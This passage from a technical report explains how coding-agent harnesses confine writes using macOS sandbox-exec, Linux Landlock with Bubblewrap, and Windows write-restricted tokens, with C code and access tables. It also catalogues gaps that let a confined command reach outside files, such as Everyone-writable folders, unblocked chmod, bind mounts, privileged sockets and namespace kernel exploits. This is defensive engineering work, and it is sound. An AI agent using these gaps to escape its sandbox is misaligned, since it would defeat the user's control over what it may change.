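Claude Code also uses `sandbox-exec`, according to gastown.dev's *macOS sandbox-exec Research Report* (2026). Its defaults, like Ana's policy, limit writing far more than reading.

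Bazel used the technique before any of these agents existed. It gives each build step, such as one run of a compiler, a working directory that contains only the files the step has declared. The sandbox is meant to reveal undeclared dependencies, which make builds hard to reproduce. Like Ana's profile, Bazel's allows operations by default and then denies writes, but it has a long list of exceptions, including the shared temporary directories and two folders in the user's `Library`, one for logs and one for developer tools. VirtusLab's *5.8.3 macOS Sandboxing Challenges* describes the same structure in Bazel 9.0 and advises treating it as a check on correctness rather than as a container for untrusted code. A harness that copied the list would let an agent's commands change files unrelated to the project.

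### Commands that can't start, and sandboxes inside sandboxes

According to *Sandboxing on macOS*, a sandboxed process can't apply a second profile to itself. This is a problem for commands that set up their own sandbox. If Ana's agent runs Bazel, for example, Bazel is already under the agent's profile when it tries to use `sandbox-exec`, so the attempt fails.

According to VirtusLab, Bazel can then fall back to a weaker method that still prepares a separate working directory for each build step but adds no kernel policy. The build loses that check, but the agent's limit still applies because Bazel and its compilers have inherited the outer profile. Users who would rather see an error can name the stronger method, `darwin-sandbox`, in Bazel's settings.

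The same fallback would be dangerous in an agent harness. If Ana starts the harness inside a broad sandbox that allows writes to her whole home directory, the harness can no longer apply the narrower profile for `shop`. If it ran the command anyway, the command could change `Documents`, so the harness has to fail closed by refusing to run it.

Profiles can also grow too large. Lix, a variant of the package manager Nix, lists every permitted dependency of a build in the sandbox profile. Lovelace, in *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, reports that one profile produced a pattern of 66,460 units, above the maximum of 65,535, and that another crashed `sandbox-exec` during compilation. That crash happened before `sandbox-exec` could start the command, so nothing ran unprotected. A harness must not respond to such a crash by retrying the command without the sandbox. It can avoid oversized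 profiles by listing a few directories instead of thousands of files.

Some ordinary programs also fail. A developer on Apple's forums found that `sandbox-exec` refused to start `/bin/ps`, which lists running processes. `ps` is a setuid program, so it runs with the rights of the file's owner, not those of the person who starts it. The refusal is a nuisance for an agent, but it also keeps sandboxed commands from gaining extra rights through setuid programs.

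### Deprecated, but still in use

The manual page for `sandbox-exec` marks the command as deprecated and refers developers to App Sandbox. A commenter in the discussion of Igor_Wiwi's *macOS's Little-Known Command-Line Sandboxing Tool* notes that the deprecation warning was still there in macOS 26.3. `sandbox_init` has been marked deprecated since macOS 10.8, released in 2012.

Apple's support engineers gave the reason in their reply to the Lix report. Apple never documented SBPL for others, so it doesn't consider the language an official interface, and without a supported language the functions that accept it are "effectively useless". The engineers called the whole mechanism an implementation detail and said that Apple's engineers regularly have to choose between improving such details and keeping other companies' products working.

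Apple is unlikely to remove the kernel mechanism, because macOS needs it. According to jmmv.dev, `/usr/share/sandbox` contains profiles for many system services, so Apple could remove the `sandbox-exec` command but not the sandbox behind it.

In macOS 27, the 2026 release, Apple withdrew the name of a ready-made profile, and as a result the remote-login software OpenSSH failed to build with the beta. In *sandbox-darwin.c*, a thread on the OpenSSH mailing list, Janiyan (2026) quotes the new manual's warning that programs built for macOS 27 must not use the ready-made profiles and that the system will kill processes that try. One of these profiles prohibits all file writes, so an agent could hardly have used it. The warning concerns only the ready-made profiles, and Codex and Bazel supply their own profile text. In a later message, Janiyan reports that the build tools on the beta still found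 `sandbox_init` and a related function, `sandbox_apply`.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it shows only that the functions exist in a beta, not that the released system enforces a custom profile. gastown.dev found `sandbox-exec` fully working in a March 2026 test, but that test used macOS 15. Anyone shipping a harness for macOS 27 should run it there and confirm that a forbidden write fails.

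A restriction that silently stops working is worse than Apple removing `sandbox-exec`. If the tool were removed, a harness that refuses to run commands without a sandbox would stop running them, and users would notice at once. Something like a silent failure happened to Bazel around the release of macOS 10.15 in 2019, when a user reported that its network blocking no longer worked. jmmv.dev describes an initial fear that Apple had finally disabled the tool, but the cause turned out to be a known bug.

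Software can also lose its sandbox at build time. The OpenSSH developers' first fix was to build without the macOS sandbox if the ready-made profile is missing. Schwarze (2026), in *sandbox-darwin.c*, objects to this kind of fix. He maintains mandoc, which displays manual pages, and deleted its macOS sandbox because users who saw the code might believe it still protected them. He knows of no replacement that free software distributed only as source code could use.

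### Why App Sandbox is a poor fit

App Sandbox, Apple's recommended replacement, uses the same kernel mechanism with a policy Apple wrote. A developer turns it on with an entitlement, which is a declaration in the program's code signature, and can add other entitlements to adjust what the program may do. Otherwise, the program gains access to a user's files mainly when the user picks them in the system's Open dialog.

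This suits a photo editor, but an agent that Ana starts from the command line in `shop` never shows an Open dialog. It also has to run compilers, package managers and scripts that she installed herself, which read settings and libraries all over the disk. Ana wants to restrict writes and leave reads open, whereas App Sandbox normally restricts both. Some entitlements grant exceptions, but Apple's *App Sandbox* page lists their documentation as archived.

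Some developers think App Sandbox could still work. In a Hacker News discussion around a comment by simonw, mike_hearn proposes a small signed program that runs other programs inside App Sandbox. A supervisor outside the sandbox would give it access to the files it needs through bookmarks, Apple's official way of passing on file permissions. In its reply to the Lix developers, Apple also points out that programs other than apps can use App Sandbox. It recommends building a prototype, but warns that the prototype might run into the same size limits.

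The proposal would replace an undocumented language with a supported interface. It also keeps the harness outside the sandbox, so Ana could still approve individual commands to run outside the sandbox. But the supervisor would have to grant access to every directory that her tools read, and few developers could list those in advance. The Lix developers also want people to build and run their software without dealing with Apple's code signing. For an agent that must run arbitrary tools, a short SBPL profile is more practical, despite its uncertain future.

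Apple has also changed app permissions in response to AI agents. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that a beta of macOS 27.3 splits a broad permission to control the computer into two, and encourages users to restrict apps to the folders those apps need. These permissions apply to apps, and macOS generally treats a command-line program's actions as those of the terminal app it runs in. If Ana gives her terminal access to `Documents` for her own commands, an agent she starts in that terminal gets the same access.

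## Landlock: rules on directory trees in Linux

Landlock is Linux's documented counterpart to Seatbelt. Any process can use it to restrict itself, without administrator rights or changes to system-wide settings. Its maintainer, Mickaël Salaün, publishes the rights, error codes and known limitations for outside developers, so writing a Linux harness takes far less guesswork than writing a Seatbelt profile. Landlock can't block every kind of write, according to the same documentation.

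### Three system calls

A Landlock policy grants access rights on directories. Each right allows one kind of action, such as deleting a file or opening one for writing. A launcher sets up the policy with three system calls and then starts the command.

`landlock_create_ruleset` creates a ruleset from a list of *handled* rights. Once the ruleset is in force, the kernel refuses a handled right everywhere except where a rule grants it. With one exception, Landlock doesn't check rights that are missing from the list.

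Landlock restricts only the rights on an explicit list, so that, as Salaün explains, a system update doesn't make the sandbox stricter. If the kernel instead refused everything it could check, an update that added a new right would block actions that had worked before. An older kernel rejects a list that contains a right it doesn't support, with the error EINVAL. To find out in advance which restrictions the kernel supports, the launcher can call the same function with a special flag, and the kernel returns its Landlock ABI version, the number that stands for those restrictions.

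`landlock_add_rule` adds a rule that grants specified rights on everything beneath a directory. The launcher opens the directory and passes its file descriptor rather than its path, and the kernel ties the rule to the directory itself. Symbolic links and `..` in the workspace's path therefore matter only when the launcher opens it. If Ana renames `shop` while a command is running, the rule still applies to the renamed directory.

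A directory must exist before a rule can be added for it. If another process deletes that directory and creates a new one with the same name, the rule doesn't apply to the new one, so the command can no longer write there. This is inconvenient but doesn't weaken the confinement.

`landlock_restrict_self` enforces the ruleset on the calling thread. The thread is then in a Landlock domain, which combines this ruleset with any earlier ones. Its future child processes inherit the domain, which stays in force when a process starts a new program. No call removes a ruleset from a domain, so a process can only restrict itself further. As on macOS, the restriction doesn't affect files that are already open, so the launcher has to close descriptors that the command doesn't need.

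A domain also restricts ptrace, the Linux interface that debuggers use to read and change another process's memory. A sandboxed process can use ptrace only on processes in its own domain or in one nested inside it. Without this restriction, a command might take over Ana's text editor, which runs outside the sandbox, and use it to change `Documents`.

### Privileges and threads

Landlock requires an unprivileged process to set an attribute called `no_new_privs` before it can apply a ruleset. From then on, neither the process nor its descendants can gain rights by starting a program. `sudo` still starts, but without administrator rights, so it can't do its work. Without this requirement, an ordinary process could impose a ruleset on a setuid program such as `sudo`, which would then run with administrator rights under restrictions its developers never expected, and an attacker might exploit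 the resulting errors.

Setting the attribute and enforcing the ruleset used to take two calls. If the second one failed, the process could no longer gain more rights but had no sandbox. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026) adds a flag that sets the attribute only if the kernel has enforced the ruleset. A launcher still has to check that the call succeeded before starting the command.

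`landlock_restrict_self` normally restricts only the thread that calls it and any threads or processes it creates later. If a program starts worker threads before sandboxing itself, those workers may still be able to write anywhere, even though the call succeeded.

ABI 8 remedies this with a flag called TSYNC, which applies the ruleset to all threads of the process at once. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1* (2026) likens it to the flag of the same name in seccomp, the kernel's filter for system calls. TSYNC overrides any Landlock policy the other threads already had, so a thread can lose additional restrictions. This reduces security only slightly, because threads that share memory can't be protected from one another anyway.

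A new child process starts with a single thread, so an agent harness can avoid the problem on every kernel by enforcing the ruleset in the child, as it does with a Seatbelt profile.

### A ruleset for `shop`

The following C code runs in the child process and confines writes to Ana's workspace. It omits the error checks that a real launcher needs after every call.

```c
#define FS(right) LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_##right

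struct landlock_ruleset_attr policy = {
    .handled_access_fs =
        FS(WRITE_FILE)  | FS(TRUNCATE)   |
        FS(REMOVE_FILE) | FS(REMOVE_DIR) |
        FS(MAKE_REG)    | FS(MAKE_DIR)   | FS(MAKE_SYM) |
        FS(MAKE_FIFO)   | FS(MAKE_SOCK)  |
        FS(MAKE_CHAR)   | FS(MAKE_BLOCK) |
        FS(REFER),
};
int ruleset = landlock_create_ruleset(&policy, sizeof(policy), 0);

struct landlock_path_beneath_attr rule = {
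    .allowed_access = policy.handled_access_fs,
    .parent_fd = open("/home/ana/shop", O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC),
};
landlock_add_rule(ruleset, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &rule, 0);
close(rule.parent_fd);

/* add rules for /tmp and /dev/null here */

prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
landlock_restrict_self(ruleset, 0);
close(ruleset);
/* start the shell with the model's command */
```

The list contains the rights to open a file for writing, truncate it, delete files and directories, and create each type of file. MAKE_REG, for example, is the right to create a regular file. REFER covers moves and links between directories. The `O_PATH` flag gives a descriptor that identifies the directory without opening its contents.

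The ruleset deliberately doesn't handle the rights for reading files, listing directories and executing programs, so Ana's commands can read and run everything they could before. A launcher that handled these rights would have to grant access to every compiler, library and settings file the commands need.

The rule for `/tmp` looks the same as the one for `shop`. The rule for `/dev/null` refers to a single file, so it can only grant rights that apply to files, here WRITE_FILE and TRUNCATE. Programs that use shared memory also need a rule for `/dev/shm`, where they create files, and programs that open their own terminal windows need rules for the terminal devices.

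With these rules in place, a command can create, edit and delete `shop/cart.js`. Opening `/home/ana/shop-old/cart.js` for writing fails with EACCES, "permission denied", because no rule applies to `shop-old` or any directory above it. The command can empty `shop` but can't delete or rename `shop` itself, because that would change an entry in `/home/ana`, where it has no rights. A ruleset contains only grants, and the grant on `shop` covers everything beneath it, so the command can still change `shop/.git`.

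### How rules and layers combine

When a process tries to change a file, the kernel collects the rights that rules grant on that file and the directories above it. Within one ruleset, a single matching rule is enough to grant a right, so a narrower rule can't remove a right that a broader one grants.

A process that already has a ruleset can enforce another. Each enforced ruleset forms a layer, and all layers have to agree. Let a process have the layers 1 to n. Let Hᵢ be the rights that layer i handles, and Gᵢ(d) the rights that its rules grant on a file or directory d. For an object o, let U(o) be o together with all directories above it on the path. Landlock then permits right a on o exactly if

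for all i from 1 to n: a ∉ Hᵢ, or a ∈ Gᵢ(d) for some d ∈ U(o).

When a process creates or deletes a file, o is the file's parent directory. If the action needs several rights, each must satisfy the formula. The first half of the formula does not apply to REFER, which every layer denies unless a rule grants it. The ordinary file permissions must also allow the action.

Suppose the harness enforces the ruleset above, and the project's test runner then adds its own. That second ruleset is meant to allow writes only in `shop/build`, but a bug makes it allow writes in `Documents` too.

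| A test writes to | Harness's layer | Test runner's layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shop/build/report.html` | grants | grants | allowed |
| `shop/cart.js` | grants | refuses | EACCES |
| `Documents/contract.pdf` | refuses | grants | EACCES |

The bug does no harm because the second layer can't restore access that the first one blocks. Tools that sandbox themselves with Landlock therefore keep working inside the agent's sandbox, whereas on macOS a second Seatbelt profile fails.

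A thread can have at most 16 layers. After that, `landlock_restrict_self` returns the error E2BIG. Salaün warns that the limit can affect shells and container managers, which start programs that may also sandbox themselves. A tool that hits the limit can't add its own restriction, but the existing layers remain in force.

### Moving and linking files

Since the directories above a file determine its rights, moving or hard-linking the file into another directory can change them.

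Within one directory, renaming a file needs only the rights to delete and create files there. To move or hard-link a file into a different directory, the command also needs REFER in both directories, and three further conditions:

- It must have the right to create that type of file in the destination. Otherwise it gets EACCES.
- For a move, it must have the right to remove that type of file from the source. Otherwise it gets EACCES.
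- The file must not gain rights by changing directories. Otherwise the command gets EXDEV.

An attempt that lacks only the REFER right also fails with EXDEV. If an attempt violates several conditions, EACCES takes precedence. In the following cases, `shop`, `shop/src`, `/tmp` and `Documents` are all on one filesystem.

| Attempt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| rename `shop/cart.js` to `shop/basket.js` | allowed | same directory |
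| move `shop/cart.js` to `shop/src` | allowed | the same rights apply in both directories |
| move `/tmp/out.js` to `shop` | allowed | both rules grant the same rights |
| move `shop/draft.pdf` over `Documents/contract.pdf` | EACCES | no right to create or delete in `Documents` |
| move `Documents/letter.txt` to `shop` | EACCES | no right to delete from `Documents` |
| hard-link `Documents/letter.txt` into `shop` | EXDEV | creating the name is permitted, but `Documents` lacks REFER and the letter would become writable |
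| hard-link `shop/cart.js` into `Documents` | EACCES | no right to create in `Documents` |

The condition on gaining rights also applies to moves between two directories that both have REFER. Suppose Ana adds an `archive` directory to the policy, where commands may move log files and delete old ones but not edit them. The rule grants MAKE_REG, REMOVE_FILE and REFER, and withholds WRITE_FILE and TRUNCATE. A command can move `shop/october.log` to `archive` because the file only loses rights. Moving it back fails with EXDEV because the log would become editable. The guide calls directories like `archive` sinkhole directories and recommends giving directories consistent rights to avoid them.

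Linux returns the error EXDEV when a program tries to rename a file across two filesystems. Many programs already handle it. On EXDEV, `mv` copies the file and then deletes the original, so `mv archive/october.log shop/` still succeeds. The copy in `shop` is a new file, so editing it doesn't affect any other hard links to the original.

REFER is the only right that a ruleset denies even when the launcher doesn't list it. ABI 1 had no such right and blocked every move and link between directories. If later versions had allowed them by default, old programs would have lost that protection on new kernels. A launcher that omits REFER therefore creates a sandbox that is too strict. Moves between directories in `shop` become slow copies, and tools that rely on hard links may fail.

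These checks keep a command from creating a hard link between a permitted and a forbidden directory. They don't help with links that already existed, such as the ones pnpm made when Ana installed her packages.

### Which kernel has which version

The guide's October 2026 edition describes twelve ABI versions, but it follows the kernel's development branch. The table lists the release that introduced each version.

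| ABI | Linux | What it added | What it means for writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | rights to read, execute, write, create and delete | basic write control; moves and links between directories always fail |
| 2 | 5.19 | REFER | **a policy can permit moves and links between directories** |
| 3 | 6.2 | TRUNCATE | **a policy can refuse truncation** |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP ports | none |
| 5 | 6.10 | ioctl commands to devices | **a policy can refuse commands that change a device's state** |
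| 6 | 6.12 | signals and abstract UNIX sockets | cuts some connections to processes outside the sandbox |
| 7 | 6.15 | control over logging | makes refused writes easier to find |
| 8 | 7.0 | enforcement on all threads | closes a gap in programs that sandbox themselves |
| 9 | 7.1 | pathname UNIX sockets | **a policy can cut off outside processes that might write on request** |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports; silencing of chosen log entries | none |
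| 11 | 7.3 | flag for `no_new_privs` | none directly |
| 12 | probably 7.4 | capabilities and namespaces | **a policy can close off parts of the kernel that attackers use to escape** |

The entry for ABI 12 is an inference. In Salaün's *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, dated 26 July 2026, he was still asking a colleague to review part of the code for it, and his August pull request for Linux 7.3 doesn't list it among the changes. Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October, according to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026), and 7.4 was still in testing in mid-November, with a stable release expected around 20 December. So ABI 11 is the newest version in a released kernel. It may stay the newest on many machines for years, because Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, plans to make 7.3 the next one with long-term support.

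A harness should query the running kernel for its Landlock ABI version, because the release number alone doesn't determine which features are available. A distributor may leave Landlock out of the kernel, in which case the query returns ENOSYS, or include it but disable it at boot, in which case the query returns EOPNOTSUPP. Distributors also sometimes add newer features to older kernels.

Write confinement requires Landlock ABI 3 or later. The guide's sample code drops every right that the kernel doesn't support. This is safe for REFER, because an ABI 1 kernel blocks moves between directories anyway, but without TRUNCATE a command can empty any file that Ana's account can write to, including her contracts. If the kernel has no Landlock, the sample prints a message and continues. This best-effort approach suits a media player, for which Landlock is extra protection, but whether an agent may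 run under a weakened policy is a separate decision.

### Devices, sockets and namespaces

The later versions concern indirect writes. An ioctl is a system call that sends a command to a device driver. It needs an open device but no write call, so the right to write doesn't cover it. This matters most for terminals, because on older systems, or with certain settings, a program can use ioctls to control other processes on the same terminal, and those may be outside the sandbox. The ABI 5 right applies only to devices that the process opens after the restriction takes effect, so an inherited terminal stays fully usable. The harness should connect the sandboxed command to pipes instead.

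UNIX sockets let a process send requests to another process on the same machine. For example, a container service running with administrator rights accepts requests through a socket and may create files wherever a request specifies. The service is outside the sandboxed process tree, so the rules on files never apply to its writes. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) introduces a right for connecting to sockets that appear as files. The kernel checks this right only for sockets created by a process outside the domain, so a test can still connect to a database it started. If Ana's harness handles the right and grants it nowhere, her commands also lose access to the program that holds her SSH keys. She may want that, or she may need a rule that allows that one socket.

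Abstract UNIX sockets don't exist in the filesystem. Since ABI 6, a ruleset can forbid connections to abstract sockets created outside the Landlock domain, but it can't make exceptions for particular sockets.

The most recent addition limits what an attacker can reach inside the kernel. A namespace gives a process its own version of something that processes normally share, such as the list of mounted filesystems. Most distributions let an ordinary user create a user namespace, where a process holds all capabilities, the separate powers that make up administrator rights. These capabilities apply only within the namespace, but they let the process reach kernel code that ordinary programs normally can't. Salaün's *[PATCH v2 0/9] Landlock* (2026) lists seven vulnerabilities, three of them from 2026, that attackers could exploit only with capabilities gained this way. Such a flaw can defeat the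 sandbox along with the kernel's other protections.

`no_new_privs` doesn't prevent this, because the process gains its capabilities by creating a namespace, not by starting a program. With ABI 12, a ruleset can list the namespace types and capabilities that a process may use. The guide advises handling both, since leaving out either one keeps part of the route open. These restrictions break some programs, such as web browsers that isolate their pages in namespaces.

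### Writes that Landlock can't refuse

No released version of Landlock can restrict `chmod`, `chown`, `setxattr` or `utime`, the calls that change a file's permissions, owner, extended attributes and timestamps. Salaün says future versions will. A command confined to `shop` can still change who may open the files in `Documents`, though their contents stay intact and Ana can restore the permissions once she notices. Landlock alone therefore doesn't meet the definition of write confinement, which includes attributes that a process changes on purpose.

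A seccomp filter could block every `chmod` call, but it can't check the path, so it would also stop a build script from marking its own output as executable. A read-only mount blocks attribute changes only on the files it covers and doesn't affect the workspace, which is a good reason to use Bubblewrap together with Landlock.

Truncation has a smaller gap, even on new kernels. On some filesystems, a program that has opened a file for writing can shorten it without the TRUNCATE right by using `fallocate` to remove a piece from the middle. A policy that allows editing but forbids shortening is therefore unreliable. The guide recommends granting WRITE_FILE and TRUNCATE together or not at all, as the ruleset for `shop` does.

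A bind mount can also change what a rule covers, because it makes the same directory and files appear at a second path. If an administrator has bind-mounted `Documents` at `shop/docs`, the rule for `shop` makes the letters in `Documents` writable through that path. The launcher should check for mounts inside the workspace before it starts a command.

OverlayFS, which containers use widely, combines two or more directories, called layers, into a merged directory. It stores changes to the merged directory in the upper layer and leaves the lower layers unchanged. These layers are unrelated to Landlock's ruleset layers. Landlock treats the merged directory and each layer as separate trees. If `shop` is a merged directory, a rule for it allows writes there, even though the changed data is stored in the upper directory, which has no rule. A command that opens the upper directory by its own path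 gets EACCES. The rule must therefore name the tree that the commands will use.

### Errata

Some Landlock fixes don't add a right and so don't raise the ABI version. The kernel reports them in a separate list of errata. Erratum 3 matters most for writes. It concerns a directory moved out of the tree that a bind mount exposes. A process that still has the directory open can keep using it, even though it is no longer below the mount point. Before the fix, the kernel checked only some of the relevant rules in this case, and a rename or link could give a file more rights than it should have had.

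The fixed kernel takes into account both the directories above the moved one on its own filesystem and those above the mount point. The guide for Linux 7.0 lists the fix, which users can get by updating their kernel. The bug matters more for a harness that runs in containers, where bind mounts are common, than for one that runs directly on Ana's laptop.

A harness can query the errata, but Salaün advises against doing so in nearly all applications. A program that turned off its sandbox because one fix was missing would be less protected than if it had kept the flawed sandbox.

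Erratum 4 can affect a policy that is stricter than Ana's. Only administrators can create real device files, so a cautious author might handle the right to create character devices, MAKE_CHAR, and grant it nowhere. OverlayFS marks a deleted file with a special object that resembles a character device. Older kernels require MAKE_CHAR to create this object, so container tools that create it would fail under such a policy. Linux 7.3 and later require MAKE_REG instead.

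### Why Bubblewrap has to come first

A process with Landlock filesystem restrictions can't change the arrangement of mounts. Calls to `mount` fail, as do calls to `pivot_root`, which replaces the root of the directory tree. Otherwise, a process could get around the rules by creating a user namespace and bind-mounting `Documents` inside `shop`, which would place every letter beneath a directory where it may write. The process can still use `chroot`, which only changes where its path lookups begin.

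Bubblewrap depends on the calls that Landlock blocks. It creates new namespaces, mounts the directories that the command should see, makes some of them read-only, and switches to the new root. If the harness enforced its Landlock ruleset first and then started Bubblewrap, these steps would fail and the command would never run. The order has to be this:

1. The harness starts Bubblewrap without filesystem restrictions from Landlock.
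2. Bubblewrap creates the namespaces and mounts, and starts a small helper program inside them.
3. The helper opens `shop` and the other writable roots, creates the ruleset and enforces it on itself.
4. The helper starts the shell with the model's command.

The helper has to open the directories after Bubblewrap has finished, because the harness may see a different directory tree. On a kernel with ABI 12, the helper can also forbid new namespaces. The ones Bubblewrap created stay usable, since Landlock always permits the namespaces a process is already in.

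The same ban applies to any process that a sandboxed command starts. If Ana's agent runs a build tool that calls Bubblewrap, or a container program that mounts filesystems under her own account, the tool fails inside the Landlock sandbox. Bubblewrap also fails if Ana starts the whole harness under her own Landlock policy and the harness then tries to use it. In that case the harness can still add another Landlock layer, but it can't use the read-only mounts.

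## Restricted tokens: a second access check in Windows

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows had no ready-made equivalent of the sandboxes on macOS and Linux. A Landlock ruleset or Seatbelt profile is attached to a process and lists where that process may write. Windows instead stores permissions with the files and checks them against the process's identity. OpenAI therefore had to run the agent's commands with a weaker identity, called a restricted token, and also add entries to the workspace's permissions.

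### The ordinary check

Every Windows process has an access token, an object that records the account the process runs as. When Ana starts a program, its token contains security identifiers (SIDs) for her account, her groups, her current login session, and Everyone, a group that covers all ordinary accounts. The token also holds privileges, which are special powers such as taking ownership of any file.

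On an NTFS disk, each file and directory has an owner and usually an access control list, or ACL. Each ACL entry allows or denies certain rights to one SID. The ACL of Ana's `Documents` typically has three entries, which give full control to the operating system, administrators and Ana.

A program that opens a file requests specific rights, such as reading or writing data. Microsoft's *Access Checks, part 2* outlines how Windows decides whether to grant them. Windows goes through the entries in the file's access control list (ACL) in order and skips those whose security identifier (SID) isn't in the program's token. An allow entry allows the requested rights it covers. A deny entry ends the check with a refusal if it covers a requested right that hasn't yet been allowed. Windows grants access once all the requested rights have been allowed, and refuses it if the ACL ends first.

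A few rules override the entries. A file without an ACL is open to everyone, but a file with an empty ACL is closed. According to Microsoft's *2.5.3.2 Access Check Algorithm Pseudocode*, the owner may always read and change the ACL, and a process with the take-ownership privilege may always change the owner.

The ACL belongs to the file, so Windows checks the same entries even if a program's path uses a short name such as `DOCUME~1` or goes through a junction. But the ordinary check can't distinguish Ana's word processor from a command that a model proposed, because both have her SID.

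### Making a weaker copy of a token

The Windows function `CreateRestrictedToken` copies a token and weakens the copy. It can disable SIDs, remove privileges and add a second list of SIDs.

A disabled SID becomes *deny-only*, which means Windows ignores it in allow entries but still applies it in deny entries. If the function deleted the SID instead, deny entries for it would stop matching and the weaker token might gain access. Disabling the Administrators group is useful when Ana has started the harness with administrator rights, but it doesn't protect `Documents`, which Ana can change through her own SID. Disabling her own SID would stop the commands from reading her files as well as changing them.

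Removing privileges matters because some override ACLs. A process with the restore privilege, which is meant for backup software, can write to any file. The flag `DISABLE_MAX_PRIVILEGE` removes every privilege except the one that lets a process reach a file without access to the directories above it. In a post on practical sandboxing published by Microsoft, an engineer explains that a great many Windows functions fail without this privilege. The engineer also prefers removing all the others to listing which ones should go, because new versions of Windows keep adding privileges.

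The second list contains *restricting SIDs*. If a token has any, Windows runs the ordinary check twice, once with the token's enabled SIDs and once with the restricting SIDs, and both runs must grant the request. A restricting SID can therefore never give a process access that its user lacks.

Restricting SIDs don't have to belong to a real user or group. A program can make up a SID that no account has, known as a *synthetic SID*, and put it in ACL entries. Those entries have no effect on ordinary programs, whose tokens don't contain the SID. A harness can use these entries to mark the directories that its commands may change.

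An ordinary program needs no special privilege to start a process with a restricted copy of its own token, according to Microsoft's *Restricted Tokens*. Child processes normally receive the same token. A command can call `CreateRestrictedToken` itself, but it can't widen its access because the new token keeps only the restricting SIDs that appear in both the existing token's list and the list passed to the function, according to Microsoft's *CreateRestrictedToken function (securitybaseapi.h)*.

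That rule causes problems when one sandbox runs inside another. Suppose Ana starts the harness inside an outer sandbox that uses a different synthetic SID. The two lists then have only Everyone and the login session in common, so the harness's commands can't write to `shop`. As with two Landlock layers, the nested sandboxes are never weaker than the outer one alone, but with restricted tokens they are usually too strict to be useful.

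### Restricting only the writes

With an ordinary restricted token, Windows applies both checks to reads as well as writes, so a compiler could open a library only if the library's ACL had an entry for one of the restricting SIDs. The `WRITE_RESTRICTED` flag, introduced in Windows Vista, creates a *write-restricted token*, for which Windows applies the second check only to writes.

To state the rule exactly, let E be the token's enabled SIDs and S its restricting SIDs. Let A(o, X) be the rights that the ordinary check grants on an object o to a process with the SIDs X. A write-restricted token has right a on o exactly if

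a ∈ A(o, E), and (a is not a write right, or a ∈ A(o, S)).

So for a write, Ana's normal identity must have permission, and so must at least one restricting SID. Deny entries count in both checks.

Windows uses write-restricted tokens for some of its own services. Microsoft's *Write-restricted token* gives the example of the Windows Firewall service, whose list of restricting SIDs contains the service's own SID and those for its login session, Everyone, and all write-restricted services. The ACL of the firewall log folder has an entry for the service's own SID, so the service can write there. Elsewhere on the disk, it can write only where Everyone or the shared SID may write. The post says this approach takes a lot of work because developers have to find every place where their service writes. This is easier for a harness because its policy starts from a known workspace.

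This code creates such a token for one of the agent's commands. It omits error checks and the steps that look up the SIDs.

```c
SID_AND_ATTRIBUTES list[3] = {
    { everyone, 0 }, { login_session, 0 }, { sandbox_write, 0 }
};
HANDLE restricted;

CreateRestrictedToken(own_token,
    DISABLE_MAX_PRIVILEGE | WRITE_RESTRICTED,
    0, NULL,      /* SIDs to disable */
    0, NULL,      /* privileges to remove: the first flag covers them */
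    3, list,      /* restricting SIDs */
    &restricted);
```

Before starting the command, the harness should add an entry for the login session to the token's default ACL. Windows uses this default as the ACL of a new process, and it usually has entries for the system, administrators and the user, none of which is on the restricting list. The engineer at Microsoft found that a process without sufficient access to itself exits almost at once with an undocumented error, even though the call that started it returns success. The need for this entry is one reason to include the login session's SID on the restricting list.

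### Ana's folders under both checks

Suppose the restricting list holds Everyone, Ana's login session and a synthetic SID called `sandbox-write`, and the harness has added an entry for `sandbox-write` to the ACL of `shop`. Ana is not an administrator. A command tries to write in five places:

| Place | SIDs with write permission | First check | Second check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `shop` | Ana, `sandbox-write` | passes through Ana | passes through `sandbox-write` | allowed |
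| `Documents` | Ana | passes through Ana | fails | refused |
| `C:\Exchange`, a shared folder | Everyone | passes through Everyone | passes through Everyone | **allowed** |
| `C:\Builds`, another shared folder | Authenticated Users | passes through that group | fails | refused |
| a licence file in `shop` that an administrator owns | Administrators, `sandbox-write` | fails | passes through `sandbox-write` | refused |

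`Documents` is safe because the second check doesn't include Ana's own SID. The licence file shows that a grant to the sandbox can't replace a permission Ana lacks. The agent can read any of the five places that Ana can read.

The command can write to `C:\Exchange` although nobody gave the sandbox permission. The Everyone group is both in Ana's token and on the restricting list, so a single ACL entry granting it write access satisfies both checks. In the formula, that entry makes both a ∈ A(o, E) and a ∈ A(o, S) true, whether or not `sandbox-write` appears in the ACL. `C:\Builds` may be just as open to the computer's users, but its entry for Authenticated Users, the group of all accounts that have logged in, satisfies only the first check because that group is not on the restricting list.

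Files without an ACL behave like `C:\Exchange`, because both checks grant everything.

### Folders that are open to Everyone

OpenAI's *Sandboxing*, an older page from when Codex's Windows support was experimental, warns that the sandbox can't prevent a command from creating, changing or deleting files in a directory where the Everyone group has write permission. Codex scans for such directories and recommends that the user remove that permission.

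The same page describes the mechanism as a restricted token derived from an AppContainer profile. AppContainer is a separate Windows isolation system, which Wiesen writes that OpenAI considered and rejected. The commit *Windows Sandbox*, which added the alpha version to Codex, already describes a restricted-token sandbox that manages ACLs. The warning also supports Wiesen's account, because an entry for Everyone is enough to let in a process with a write-restricted token but not an AppContainer process. The page's older wording may come from "capability SID", an AppContainer term that the commit uses in describing the restricted-token sandbox.

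An experiment in Tyranid's Lair's *Empirically Assessing Windows Service Hardening* (2020) gives some idea of how much stays writable in practice. It used tokens for a service that didn't exist and counted how many objects belonging to the same service account, including files, registry keys and processes, the tokens could change. Ordinary tokens could change 65% of 300 objects for one account and 63% of 574 for another. Write-restricted tokens could change none for the first account and four for the second. All four were events, which programs use to signal one another, and their ACLs were open to Everyone.

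The restricting list in that experiment was much like the one in Ana's example, and the only objects still writable were the kind the rule predicts. But the author ran it only once, in a Windows 10 virtual machine with little extra software. On a computer where Ana has installed programs for years, some installer may well have given Everyone write access to a folder, so the scan is worth running there.

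A scan shows only the state of the disk when it runs. It should include files without an ACL. It also has to cover the contents of directories that Ana can't open herself, because the one privilege left in the token lets a command reach a file inside them by its path.

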